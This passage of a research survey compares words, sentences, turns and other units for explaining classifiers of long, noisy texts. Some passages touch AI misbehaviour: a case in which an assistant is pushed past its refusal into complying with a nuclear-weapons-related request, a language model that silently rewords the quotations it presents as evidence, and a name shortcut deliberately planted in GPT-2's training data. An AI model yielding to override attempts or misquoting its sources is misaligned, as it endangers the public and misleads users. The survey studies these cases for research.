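To test whether the blocks made medical sense, Stremmel and colleagues ran their method on 20 discharge summaries and Sampling and Occlusion on 20 others. For every diagnosis or procedure that truly applied, they took the five highest-scoring blocks from each method. As a third method, they picked blocks at random. They then drew 400 block-diagnosis pairs from each of the three methods, and two clinicians independently rated all 1,200 as informative or uninformative without knowing which method had produced them.

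| Method | Informative blocks, first clinician | Informative blocks, second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 of 400 | 75 of 400 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 of 400 | 45 of 400 |
| Random choice | 7 of 400 | 10 of 400 |

The clinicians gave the same rating 96% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each of them called about 90% of the blocks uninformative, and two people doing so at random would agree 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. This is high, so the two clinicians evidently had a similar idea of what counts as informative.

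The Masked Sampling Procedure found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as Sampling and Occlusion, and many more than random choice, but the clinicians still rejected more than four fifths of its blocks. This may be partly because it had to supply five blocks per diagnosis. If a summary mentions a condition in only one block, at most one of the five can be informative, so even a perfect method would score 20%. The results were better when Stremmel and colleagues counted only the highest-ranked blocks.

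The comparison between the two methods is also less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The methods explained different summaries, and one set may have contained more obvious evidence. The significance tests treat all 400 ratings as independent, although they come from only 20 summaries per method.

An earlier review by one clinician suggests that the masking probability affects how many of the selected blocks are informative. At a probability of 0.1, 35 of 117 blocks (30%) were informative. The share fell to 23% at 0.3, 22% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.9, compared with 5% for random blocks. Stremmel and colleagues think a low probability better isolates the effect of each block. The review's best result was higher than the 18% in the blind test, possibly because it masked each block about 1,000 times instead of 100, though the samples also differed.

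In some of the informative blocks, context makes damaged text understandable. One block for "aortocoronary bypass status" ended "s p cabg complicated", where "s" and "p" make sense only next to "cabg". Another block contained "nstemi", an abbreviation for a type of heart attack, and matched a diagnosis whose name does not contain that sequence of letters. These examples support showing some context, but neither needed a complete sentence.

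The experiment can't show that blocks are better than words, because both methods scored blocks. It also measured medical relevance, not what the classifier used. Finally, the clinicians only rated the extracts and did not use them to reach a diagnosis or catch the classifier's mistakes.

### From ten-token blocks to sentences

A year later, *XAIQA* (Stremmel, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) used the same masking procedure with sentences instead of fixed blocks. It was meant to create examples for systems that answer questions about medical records. Each diagnosis became a question, such as whether the patient had a history of acid reflux, and the sentence with the highest importance score became the answer. The paper used sentences to get "more natural answer spans" and did not test whether sentence scores were more accurate than block scores.

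The software that split the text into sentences doesn't split bulleted or numbered lists by default, so it could treat a whole section as one sentence. The answer to the reflux question, for example, ran from "Past Medical History" through dementia, osteoporosis and "GERD" (reflux disease) to the fact that the patient lived in a nursing home. About 34% of the top answers contained the medical history section. Long units have an advantage in this procedure because masking an entire list removes more evidence than masking one short sentence.

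The researchers think the extra context helps a human reader but not a system learning to give short answers. They therefore added a step that splits long answers at bullets, semicolons and list numbers, and keeps the piece closest in meaning to the question. The classifier's behaviour still determines which long sentence is chosen, but the added step picks the piece the reader sees by its similarity to the name of the diagnosis. That piece may not be the one that most affected the classifier.

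Two physicians rated 200 of these answers before the extra step. One judged 33 of them wrong, and the other judged 47 wrong. These results aren't comparable with those of the 2022 blind test, which look far worse. The 2023 answers came from the highest-scoring examples in a large collection. They also used one sentence per diagnosis instead of five blocks, and a sentence usually contains more text than a ten-token block.

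A fairer comparison is with the study's two similarity methods, which picked the sentence most similar to the diagnosis. The masking procedure produced 45 answers that matched the diagnosis through an abbreviation, compared with 12 and 2 for the similarity methods. It also more often found indirect evidence, such as a levothyroxine prescription, which suggests an underactive thyroid. In noisy text, this is an advantage over searching for the name of the disease.

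Cleaning the text can improve accuracy but make the evidence harder to read. In the 2023 experiments, removing punctuation, dates and names raised the average precision of one version of Big Bird from 0.58 to 0.66, but it also removed the punctuation that a sentence splitter needs. A developer who wants both accuracy and readable evidence could record the sentence boundaries before cleaning and use them later to group the tokens into sentences.

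### Highlights that miss the expected evidence

Explanation methods can fail on long documents even when the text has no spelling mistakes. In *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards*, Beckh, Jacob and colleagues (2024) worked with about 1,000 technical standards in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The task was to assess the standards' technological suitability, and each document could have several labels. Explanations from the two methods tested took at least five minutes on average and did not overlap with the marked evidence at all.

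This makes the explanations implausible but not necessarily unfaithful, since the classifier may have relied on passages that no expert would cite. The researchers discuss possible causes in the task, the model and the explanation method.

A later study of hospital notes by some of the same researchers had a much better result. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined classifiers that assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Professional coders had marked the evidence in these documents, and the phrases they marked averaged about two tokens, such as "hypertension" or its abbreviation "HTN". In roughly 80% of cases, the best classifier's explanation included at least one of the marked tokens.

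Requiring only one correct token is lenient, and exact matches were much rarer. The researchers argue that pointing a coder to the right area is often enough, so they also defined a "proximate match", in which the explanation overlaps every marked phrase and any tokens outside those phrases lie within ten tokens of one. Their strictest category, for explanations that share no token with the marked evidence, may be too harsh, because about half of these explanations highlighted an equivalent phrase elsewhere in the document.

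The best classifier had also learned from marked evidence, which gave its explanations an advantage that most classifiers lack. Still, the result shows that word scores can work on long, noisy documents if a short phrase is enough to justify the label. A full sentence would add little to "HTN", but it would help with "in the distant past", which a coder marked as evidence of past smoking even though the phrase doesn't mention smoking.

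### Concept scores and quotations from customer calls

Phone calls add another source of noise because speech-to-text software transcribes them. *Actionable Interpretability for Churn Classification* (Sauter, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) explains classifications of customer calls to a large European telecommunications company. The task was to tell whether the customer wanted to cancel all or part of a subscription. The system scores a few concepts, rather than words or sentences, and quotes a short passage for each.

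The final version has seven concepts, including dissatisfaction with the price, a move to a new home and a switch to another provider. GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model, reads the whole transcript once for each concept. It picks one of several set answers, each with a score from −3 to +3, and extracts snippets as evidence. A linear model then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If a customer is moving and cancelling, the score of −3 and a weight of 1.72 shift the total 5.16 points towards "cancel".

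Five people labelled each call, and the researchers took the majority label. They used 200 calls for training, half of them cancellations, and 200 for testing, 28 of them cancellations. The transcripts were noisy but not long, averaging 270 words and 20 turns.

| System | Reads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | Whole call | 0.95 |
| Concept scores | Whole call | 0.92 |
| BERTje, the company's existing classifier | First 512 tokens | 0.91 |

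The concept system therefore performed about as well as the existing classifier. The test included only 28 cancellations, though, so one or two calls could account for the difference between them. The system also needed human help, because accuracy was between 64% and 72% when the language model proposed the concepts by itself. The researchers and the company's specialists then revised the concepts and added two more.

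The snippets don't require a sentence splitter, since the language model can quote any stretch of text. Sauter and colleagues tested them by giving GPT-4 Turbo only the snippets and asking it to choose the answer for the concept again. It chose the same answer 87% of the time. This tests sufficiency, but the same model both produced and checked the evidence. The researchers did not delete the snippets to see whether the scores changed. The final prediction depends only on the seven scores, but the quoted words may not have determined each score.

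People assessed the output only informally. Staff at the company could use a dashboard that showed the concept scores and highlighted the snippets in the transcript, and early feedback was "highly positive". Sauter and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a thorough human evaluation. They did not measure whether the scores matched human judgment, or whether the snippets helped anyone understand a call faster or notice a wrong prediction. The system also has no useful snippet to quote when customers simply confirm that they are cancelling and give no reason. None of the seven concepts applied in these easy cases, so it sometimes missed the cancellation.

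About 12% of the snippets did not match the transcript exactly. Some differences came from marks added during anonymisation, but in other cases the language model had silently reworded a transcription error to make the quotation more fluent. If the software transcribed the customer's words wrongly, this rewording can turn an obvious mistake into a believable sentence that nobody said. Sauter and colleagues did not analyse the transcription errors, so it is unclear how often this happened.

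## What is the right unit for explaining a conversation?

In a conversation, the evidence for a label can be split between two speakers. Suppose a company's agent asks, "So you'd like to cancel today?", the customer answers, "Yes," and a classifier labels the call a cancellation. An explanation that highlights only "Yes" doesn't show what the customer agreed to, and one that highlights only the question includes nothing the customer said.

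The turn is the obvious unit to try first. It starts and ends where the speaker changes, so software can find it without punctuation. Readers can also see who said what, and a turn usually completes one act, such as asking, answering or refusing. Developers still have to decide what counts as a turn. Transcripts in DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews for depression research, break a single answer into several short lines. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads* (2026) therefore analyses the participant's voice in these interviews line by line and the words turn by turn.

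Turns vary far more in length than sentences do. If a customer talks for four minutes about a broken router and mentions cancelling once, highlighting the turn marks a page of text for one remark. A one-word reply, like the patient's "no" in the hospital note, has too little text to be understood alone. If a classifier needs both the agent's question and "Yes" to predict a cancellation, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, as it did for the two sentences of the "masterpiece" review. An interface that shows only the top few turns may then include just one of them.

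Joining each question to its answer solves that problem. *HireNet* (Hemamou, 2019) similarly treats each recorded job interview as a sequence of questions and answers. But a joint unit doesn't show whose words the classifier used, which in some interviews is the most important thing to know.

### Depression interviews classified from the questions

The DAIC-WOZ interviewer is Ellie, an animated character. A person in another room controls her and chooses what she says from 191 fixed prompts. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell depressed participants from the others, using either only the participant's words or only Ellie's. They had 107 interviews for training and 35 for evaluation, and 12 of those 35 were with depressed participants. The table gives F1 averaged over the two categories.

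| Classifier | Participant's words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Word-based network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both classifiers did better without reading anything the participant said, but the evaluation set is small. For Longformer, the published scores match nine errors with the participant's words and five without them. For the word-based network, they match five and four, a difference of one interview.

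Burdisso and colleagues used the word-based network to find out what the classifiers relied on, because it gives each word, as well as each interview, a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They called a word a keyword if that probability was above one half, and coloured each turn by its share of keywords. In one interview, the network given only Ellie's words based its decision on four of her questions and ignored everything else she said, including "have you been diagnosed with depression".

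Across interviews, the keywords in Ellie's turns were concentrated in a stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems, while those in the participants' turns were spread over the whole conversation. Results from Longformer confirmed the pattern. It scored 0.84 when trained on the second half of Ellie's words, the same as when trained on all of them, but only 0.60 when trained on the first half.

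The likely reason is that Ellie's controller had heard the answers. A participant who reports a diagnosis gets follow-up questions that others don't, so the questions reveal what the participant has said. A classifier that uses them relies partly on the interviewer's judgment. If an interface had highlighted each question together with its answer, a clinician would probably have assumed that the answer mattered, although this classifier never received any answers. It is safer to score the turns separately and show the neighbouring turn in a different colour as context.

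Colouring turns by their share of keywords has a drawback, because one keyword counts for more in a six-word question than in a long answer. Burdisso and colleagues didn't delete the coloured turns to check whether the prediction changed, or test whether the colours helped clinicians.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on two more collections. On Italian interviews with 116 people, Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. On DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer's words had a smaller advantage (0.73 against 0.71), although the evaluation interviews were the same 35 as before. On held-out test interviews, Longformer did worse with the interviewer's words on DAIC-WOZ (0.53 against 0.68) but better on its successor, E-DAIC (0.56 against 0.40). The shortcut exists, but its size depends on the model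 and the data.

### Topics, sentences and words

A scripted interview can also be divided by topic. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 943 transcripts of interviews that assess the risk of psychosis. The interviewer asks standard questions about 15 groups of symptoms, so software can match the interviewer's words to the script and collect everything said about a topic such as ideas of guilt. This keeps short answers with their questions and avoids splitting a long discussion into dozens of turns.

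A language model then rewrote each block as a third-person summary, a BERT classifier labelled the blocks, and the majority label became the label for the interview. Dividing the interviews by topic raised accuracy from 83.9% to 91.8%. Always answering "at risk" would have been about as accurate as the first figure, because 83.6% of the transcripts came from people at risk. Adding the summaries left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.2%.

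Fong and colleagues asked 28 clinical experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable they found several displays of the SHAP scores. Bar charts of single words averaged 2.18, and transcripts with coloured tokens averaged 2.50. Scores summed by symptom were rated 3.71 on average, and the single sentence that contributed most to the "at risk" label was rated 4.25. The experts gave the highest average rating, 4.32, to a chart of symptoms with a short written account.

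This is rare evidence that expert readers prefer sentences to words for explaining the label of a long conversation. But the sentences came from the language model's summaries, so nobody in the interview had said them. One read, "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems", where the model chose the word "admit". The experts also rated how the displays looked to them, without using the displays to assess anyone.

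Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, scored original sentences instead. Their data were 6,005 fifteen-minute segments of mathematics lessons, which trained observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. SHAP gave every sentence a score, and several language models each picked ten sentences as the most influential. When the researchers deleted the selected sentences one at a time, the predicted rating typically changed more for SHAP's selections than for the language models'.

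However, these classifiers embed each sentence separately before combining the embeddings. A pupil's "No" therefore gets the same embedding whatever the teacher asked, which is a serious limitation when the rating is about how teachers respond to pupils. Bueno and colleagues did not test turns or exchanges as units.

The unit for processing a conversation can also differ from the unit for explaining it. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether a customer is a person or a chatbot. From each of the customer's turns, the system keeps at most three words and three dialogue acts, which are short descriptions of what the turn does, such as giving the number of adults travelling. A second classifier uses these words and dialogue acts to label the whole conversation.

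This select-then-predict model adds to its selection as each turn arrives, instead of explaining the whole conversation again. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on hotel bookings and 0.99 on travel planning. About 70% of evaluators preferred its reports to ordinary attribution scores. The reports also included written explanations and charts, so the preference is weak evidence about the value of turns, words or dialogue acts as units of explanation.

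### Finding the turn first, then the sentence

A long turn is less of a problem if the explanation goes on to pick out a sentence within it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me Why*, did this for a system that discusses a pupil's behaviour with a teacher and then recommends what to do. The first step scores each turn *i*:

gᵢ = log P(advice | conversation up to turn *i*) − log P(advice | conversation up to turn *i* − 1)

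*P* is the probability that the language model gives to its own recommendation. If adding a turn raises it from 0.02 to 0.08, the turn scores log 4, or about 1.4. A reply is scored with its question already in place, so even "Yes" can score highly. But when a teacher mentions the same fact twice, the first mention usually gets most of the credit.

The second step is limited to the teacher's sentences within the highest-scoring turn. It favours a sentence that supports the recommendation by itself and whose removal weakens the recommendation, which combines the ideas behind sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A reply such as "Yes" is again separated from the question it answers.

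Two experts had marked the sentences that supported each recommendation. The top-ranked sentence matched their choice 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.6% when the same method scored all the teacher's sentences without first choosing a turn. Fan and colleagues also gave the explanations to 12 trainee teachers, while 10 others used the system without them. Median trust, on a scale up to 30, rose from 17 to 19 in the group with explanations and stayed at 18 in the other. The experiment did not measure whether the trainees made better decisions.

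The method explains recommendations rather than labels. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a single turn can miss evidence spread across several. Another difficulty in conversations with AI assistants is that the most influential turn may only repeat information from an earlier one.

### Tracing a claim back through earlier turns

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) illustrates this with an airline's AI agent. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. An ordinary attribution method, which scores the whole conversation in one pass, gives its highest score to turn 27. That turn confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance, so it wouldn't help someone check the agent's statement.

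The real basis for the claim is in earlier turns. In turn 24, the agent worked out that the customer qualified. It relied on turn 23, where the customer gave a health reason for cancelling, and on turn 9, where a database lookup showed that the booking was insured. The lookup required the user ID that the customer had supplied in turn 3. The one-pass method missed both customer turns, 3 and 23.

Tokengeist recovers such chains by repeating the attribution:

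1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim. The simplest version averages the model's attention weights.
2. Give each turn the score of its strongest sentence, and keep the top three turns.
3. If the user wrote a turn, or it is part of the system's instructions, stop there. If the agent wrote it, go back to step 1 and explain that turn. If it is the result of a lookup, move to the agent's turn that requested the lookup.
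4. Stop after eight steps at most. Then, for each turn, drop any link that scores less than 85% of its strongest link.

Scoring a turn by its strongest sentence prevents a long turn from ranking highest just because it has many weak sentences, but the score then depends on a single sentence, which may be an outlier. The attention version also puts short replies at a disadvantage, because it adds up the weights of all the words in a sentence.

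To test the method, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations between users and AI agents, drawn from two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. In TauBench, which has the longer conversations, a claim is on average 6.9 steps from its furthest source. One measure was source recall, the share of original sources that a method finds. With attention weights, recall was 11% to 38% in one pass, depending on the model and collection, and 82% to 94% with recursive tracing.

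The gain was smaller with some other ways of scoring sentences, as these averages over four language models show.

| Scoring method | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, recursive | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 33.7% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 86.9% |
| AT2 (learned weighting of attention) | 39.1% | 92.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| AttnTrace (attention on random parts of the text) | 46.8% | 86.6% | 28.1% | 64.8% |
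| Similarity of meaning | 58.5% | 80.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

Recursive tracing includes more turns, and recall doesn't penalise a method for including too many. But a stricter measure that does penalise unnecessary turns also rose on TauBench, from about 22% to 69% with attention weights. The traces there average about 18 turns, in conversations that average 27, so they are useful for an investigation but too long for a short explanation.

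The method in the last row of the table finds most of the sources by comparing sentences by meaning, without using the internals of the language model it is meant to explain. High recall therefore shows that a trace is a plausible account of where the information came from, but not that the model used it. Language models also produced the benchmark's answers, although people checked a sample and settled the cases where the models disagreed most. In the TauBench experiments, the attention weights came from small open models, although GPT-4.1 had written the conversations. Recursive tracing kept its advantage when the models traced text they had generated themselves.

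An appendix compares scoring by sentence with scoring by word, using Llama-3.1-8B on ten conversations from each collection (122 claims in all). The result depended on the scoring method:

- With average attention, sentences were better on both collections. On ConFETTI they raised source recall by 13 points, and F1 for the links between turns by 16.
- AT2 showed similar gains on ConFETTI, but smaller and mixed results on TauBench.
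- With AttnTrace, words were better. On TauBench they raised source recall by 28 points and F1 for the links by 7.

Tang and colleagues explain that attention weights tend to concentrate on punctuation and common words, which matters less when a whole sentence gets one score. AttnTrace repeatedly hides parts of the text, so smaller parts give it finer control but make it much slower. Twenty conversations are too few to establish which unit is best, but they give reason to doubt that one unit suits every method.

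Tokengeist explains a claim that a language model generated, not a classifier's label, and it would be hard to apply to the depression interviews. Its tracing continues only through turns that an AI agent wrote, so it would stop after the first step in a conversation between two people. Yet Ellie's questions depended on earlier answers much as turn 28 depended on turn 24.

### Averaging a whole turn

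All of these methods start from scores for words or sentences, or from the effect of adding text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to describe a turn as a whole. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's activations (the numbers inside the model at a given token) by combining a few features from a large set. Researchers, or another language model, then name each feature from the texts that activate it most.

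Autoencoders of this kind normally process every token separately, so a long conversation produces an unmanageable number of active features. Der and colleagues average the activations over a turn first:

x̄ = (1 ÷ |T|) × Σ xₜ

*T* is the set of tokens in the turn, |*T*| is the number of tokens, and *xₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*. The autoencoder represents the average, x̄, with about 128 of its 32,768 features, however long the turn is.

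Averaging favours properties that last through the whole turn. Suppose that in a turn of 20 tokens, an angry tone adds 1 to some activation at every token, while one unusual word adds 5 to another activation at a single token. After averaging, the tone contributes 1, but the word contributes only 0.25. One decisive remark in a four-minute complaint would therefore nearly vanish, although averaging would not affect a one-token "Yes".

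The reconstruction errors show what the method gains and loses, where 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from replacing every activation with zero. The nested version trains half of its features to reconstruct turn averages and the full set to reconstruct single tokens.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
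| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged version is the most accurate on averages but worse than no explanation on single tokens. The nested version comes close to the better result on both.

In one example, an assistant had given 95 instead of 88 as the largest number under 100 without a 9 in it. Turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features represented only digits and numerical reasoning. The nested version, which also learns from turn averages, detected the mistake too. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand from 316,000 turns, and it doesn't show whether the feature would be inactive for the answer 88. Language models often get such puzzles wrong, so the feature may partly respond to the type of puzzle.

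In tests on 2,000 turns, Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, matched a list of features to the correct text out of ten 95.0% of the time with the best per-token list and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list. But when it judged which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons.

That second test suited turn-averaged features because Sonnet compared the lists with a summary of broad properties such as tone, purpose and audience. Sonnet had written the summary under instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text. The judgments were also sensitive to the procedure. In a check of the method, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons under the normal procedure but 49.1%, no better than chance, when the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer.

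Turn-level features make it practical to map how earlier turns influence later ones. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, such a map has about 5,000 points, compared with 128,000 for per-token features. Der and colleagues used a turn-level map to study a 14-turn conversation in which an assistant first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense to features for attempts to override safety rules and for nuclear weapons. A per-token map traced it to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The researchers assembled the turn-level explanation by hand, for this one conversation.

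The smaller maps are also less accurate. When the researchers changed a feature in 300 other conversations and measured the effect on later features, the turn-averaged maps predicted the size of the effect less accurately than the other two kinds. In a separate test of how prompt instructions influenced the replies, turn-averaged and per-token features gave almost the same results.

These features describe what a language model represents while it processes a turn. Der and colleagues did not use them to classify conversations, so, like Tokengeist, they don't explain a label. Language models wrote and judged the descriptions, and neither study tested whether people who see turn-level explanations judge a conversation better.

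## When is a sentence the wrong unit?

A highlighted sentence can look like a good reason for a label even when the classifier relied on one irrelevant word in it. Someone who reads a sensible complaint about a film will agree that it is negative and may never learn that the classifier relied on an actor's name. This objection to sentence-level explanations is hard to answer because the other words, which make the sentence easy to understand, also hide the classifier's reliance on the irrelevant one.

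### An actor's name in a reasonable sentence

Suppose the invented film review names its lead actor:

> Tom Hallam, so gripping in his earlier work, delivers every line here as if reading a parking ticket aloud.

Two classifiers give "negative" a probability of 0.94, and this sentence scores 0.22 in both. The first classifier responds to the insult, while the second responds to the actor's name because most training reviews that mentioned Hallam were negative.

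| Part of the sentence | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom Hallam" | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| "gripping" | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| "parking ticket" | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| "reading" and "aloud" | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All other words | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole sentence | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The sentence highlight is the same for both classifiers, and deleting the whole sentence doesn't show how they differ because it removes the name and the insult together. The word scores do show the difference. A developer can then replace "Tom Hallam" with another actor's name and run the second classifier again. If the effect of the name doesn't depend on the rest of the review, the probability will fall from 0.94 to 0.73.

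The label is still correct at 0.73, so the fault does no harm in this review. But in a favourable review of Hallam's next film, the name could raise the probability of "negative" from, say, 0.35 to 0.56 and reverse the label.

Another advantage of word scores for debugging is that words recur. Hallam's name might appear in hundreds of reviews, so a developer can compare its scores across them, whereas hardly any sentence occurs twice.

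Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created this fault deliberately in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They shortened film reviews to two sentences around an actor's name and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify them. They inserted one of two names into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They tested the classifier on about 10,000 new reviews, each with three different names. The table gives its accuracy.

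| Type of review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the inserted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name.

The researchers tested whether word scores could reveal the fault by inserting either the name from negative reviews or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution traces the output back to tokens through the network's most influential attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Switching off those heads reduced the loss of accuracy from 30 points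 to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to check, but a developer usually has to find the suspicious word among thousands. They warn that their method can mislead when a model uses the whole sentence. A language model may collect the meaning of a sentence in its final token, so the full stop could get the highest score. In that case, the sentence would be a better unit than the token.

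### The worst villain

The "worst villain" review from Rychener and colleagues is evidence for explaining by sentence, because highlighting "worst" alone doesn't show that the complaint was about the villain. They report a similar effect with "poorly".

The context helps a reader decide how serious the complaint is, but the classifier probably didn't use it. The classifier was a random forest using TF-IDF, a measure of how often each word occurs in a text, adjusted for how common the word is elsewhere. Classifiers of this type normally ignore word order. If the same review had called the screenplay the worst and used "villain" somewhere else, the output would probably have been identical. BERT does combine neighbouring words, so it is more likely to have used the context.

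The better unit depends on what the person is checking. Someone deciding whether "negative" is the right label needs to know what the document was most negative about, while a developer looking for a faulty cue needs to see single words. Sentence-level explanations are riskiest for someone who has to approve the classifier's decisions, because highlights can make people more willing to accept wrong predictions.

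### Texts with only a few sentences

Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be the better unit for short texts such as tweets, because the words depend less on one another. Sentence highlights also show less in short texts. In a one-sentence message, the highlight covers everything, and in a two-sentence text, such as Eshuijs and colleagues' shortened reviews, it can only show which sentence mattered more.

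If a highlight can cover at most 10% of a text, a 20-word sentence fits only in a text of at least 200 words. The film reviews in Zafar and colleagues' experiment were barely long enough.

At the other extreme, Rychener and colleagues suggest using paragraphs as the unit for very long texts whose sentences depend strongly on one another. They tested neither suggestion.

### Evidence that needs two passages

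Some conclusions depend on facts from more than one sentence. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. One sentence attributes the album to the band Forevermore, and another mentions that Forevermore was formed in Indianapolis. The two sentences refute the claim only when combined. A highlight of only the most important sentence would leave the reader unable to check the answer.

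In some collections, a claim often can't be verified from a single sentence. Verifying each of 400 claims from HoVer, a dataset built for reasoning over several Wikipedia articles, took an average of 2.8 sentences out of 34 candidates. The average was 1.3 on FEVER, a collection of simpler claims.

Alt and colleagues keep the sentence as the unit but choose the order carefully. In the incremental version, a language model picks the most useful sentence, then repeatedly picks the one that adds most to those already chosen. This generally brought complementary evidence to the top sooner than ranking all the sentences at once. In a controlled study, people who received ranked sentences read fewer of them and judged claims more accurately than people who received a fixed selection. The task was fact-checking, but a display of sentence highlights could use the same ordering method.

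Highlighting two sentences doesn't show the reader how they are connected. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, treat the connection as the explanation. In their dataset, SpanEx, three annotators linked phrases in one part of the input to phrases in another and labelled each link as a synonym, an antonym, or a more general or more specific term. For example, "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking" because "women" conflicts with "men" and "running" with "walking". Highlighting both sentences would mark the entire input without showing which words conflict.

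SpanEx has 7,071 examples, some of them sentence pairs and the rest claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Annotators marked links at two levels, and even the longer phrases averaged only about 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the relation. The exact phrase boundaries varied between annotators. In the sentence pairs, all three annotators marked exactly the same phrases for 24% of the longer links, but agreement rises to 65% if one shared word in each phrase counts as a match.

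Ray Choudhury and colleagues then used deletion tests to compare the annotators' links with random pairs of phrases, and with pairs where only one phrase came from an annotator. They report that six fine-tuned language models relied on links consistent with the human ones, especially those the annotators agreed on.

Their results support linked phrases as a unit for short, two-part inputs, but don't extend to long documents. The researchers discarded the 16.8% of FEVER examples that had more than one evidence sentence, because those would also have needed links between the evidence sentences. The number of possible links also grows quickly with length. A 20-sentence review has 190 sentence pairs, and a 117-sentence Wikipedia article has 6,786.

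### Facts stated several times

When two sentences make the same point, methods that delete one sentence at a time, such as Ob-HEx, can give both a score of zero.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the fact needed to answer a question appears more than once in a long document with text, charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of sampled questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. A language model did the annotation, and two people checked part of it. Correcting for the copies the model missed raises the estimate to between 30% and 33%. Repetition was most common in financial reports, affecting 14 of 26 questions, because the same figure often appears in several statements.

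The researchers then gave four models six pages each and covered either the marked location or every known copy of the fact. The table includes only questions the model answered correctly with nothing covered. For comparison, the last column uses facts that appeared to be stated only once.

| Model | Questions | Still correct, one location covered | Still correct, all copies covered | Facts stated once, location covered |
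|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, covering one copy of the fact made no difference, but covering every copy did. In these cases, a test that removes a single passage would wrongly suggest that the model hadn't used the fact. The samples are small, and the researchers selected questions for which they could locate the copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. The difference between covering one copy and covering all of them was still large in every model.

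Methods that remove many combinations of text avoid giving a repeated fact a score of zero, but they split the credit among its copies. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same material. When a fact had copies, the marked block scored about a third as much as it did without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. Together, the copies scored about as much as a single block did when the fact appeared once.

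Splitting credit among sentences that make the same point can change which point ranks first. Suppose a reviewer complains about the dialogue in four sentences and about the sound in one. The dialogue complaints together add 0.40 to the score for "negative", and the sound complaint adds 0.15. If the method divides the 0.40 equally, each dialogue sentence gets 0.10. The sound complaint then ranks first, although the dialogue complaints together add more than twice as much to the score.

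One solution is to score the four dialogue sentences as a group. They don't have to be neighbours, because the groups in Jullum and colleagues' formula can contain any features. The display can then show one of the four, with a note that the others repeat it. Finding the repetitions automatically is difficult. Yuan and colleagues' software found about 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it selected contained one. Covering the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the annotated ones.

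Even with a complete group, if two sentences state the same fact, covering either one or both can't show which one the model used. Yuan and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which passage the model read. Deletion tests can determine only the first two.

Their study is about answers to questions, where a fact is usually a specific value and copies are easy to define. Reviews and court judgments tend to repeat an argument in different words, which would make copies harder to define.

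### Citing one sentence or sixteen

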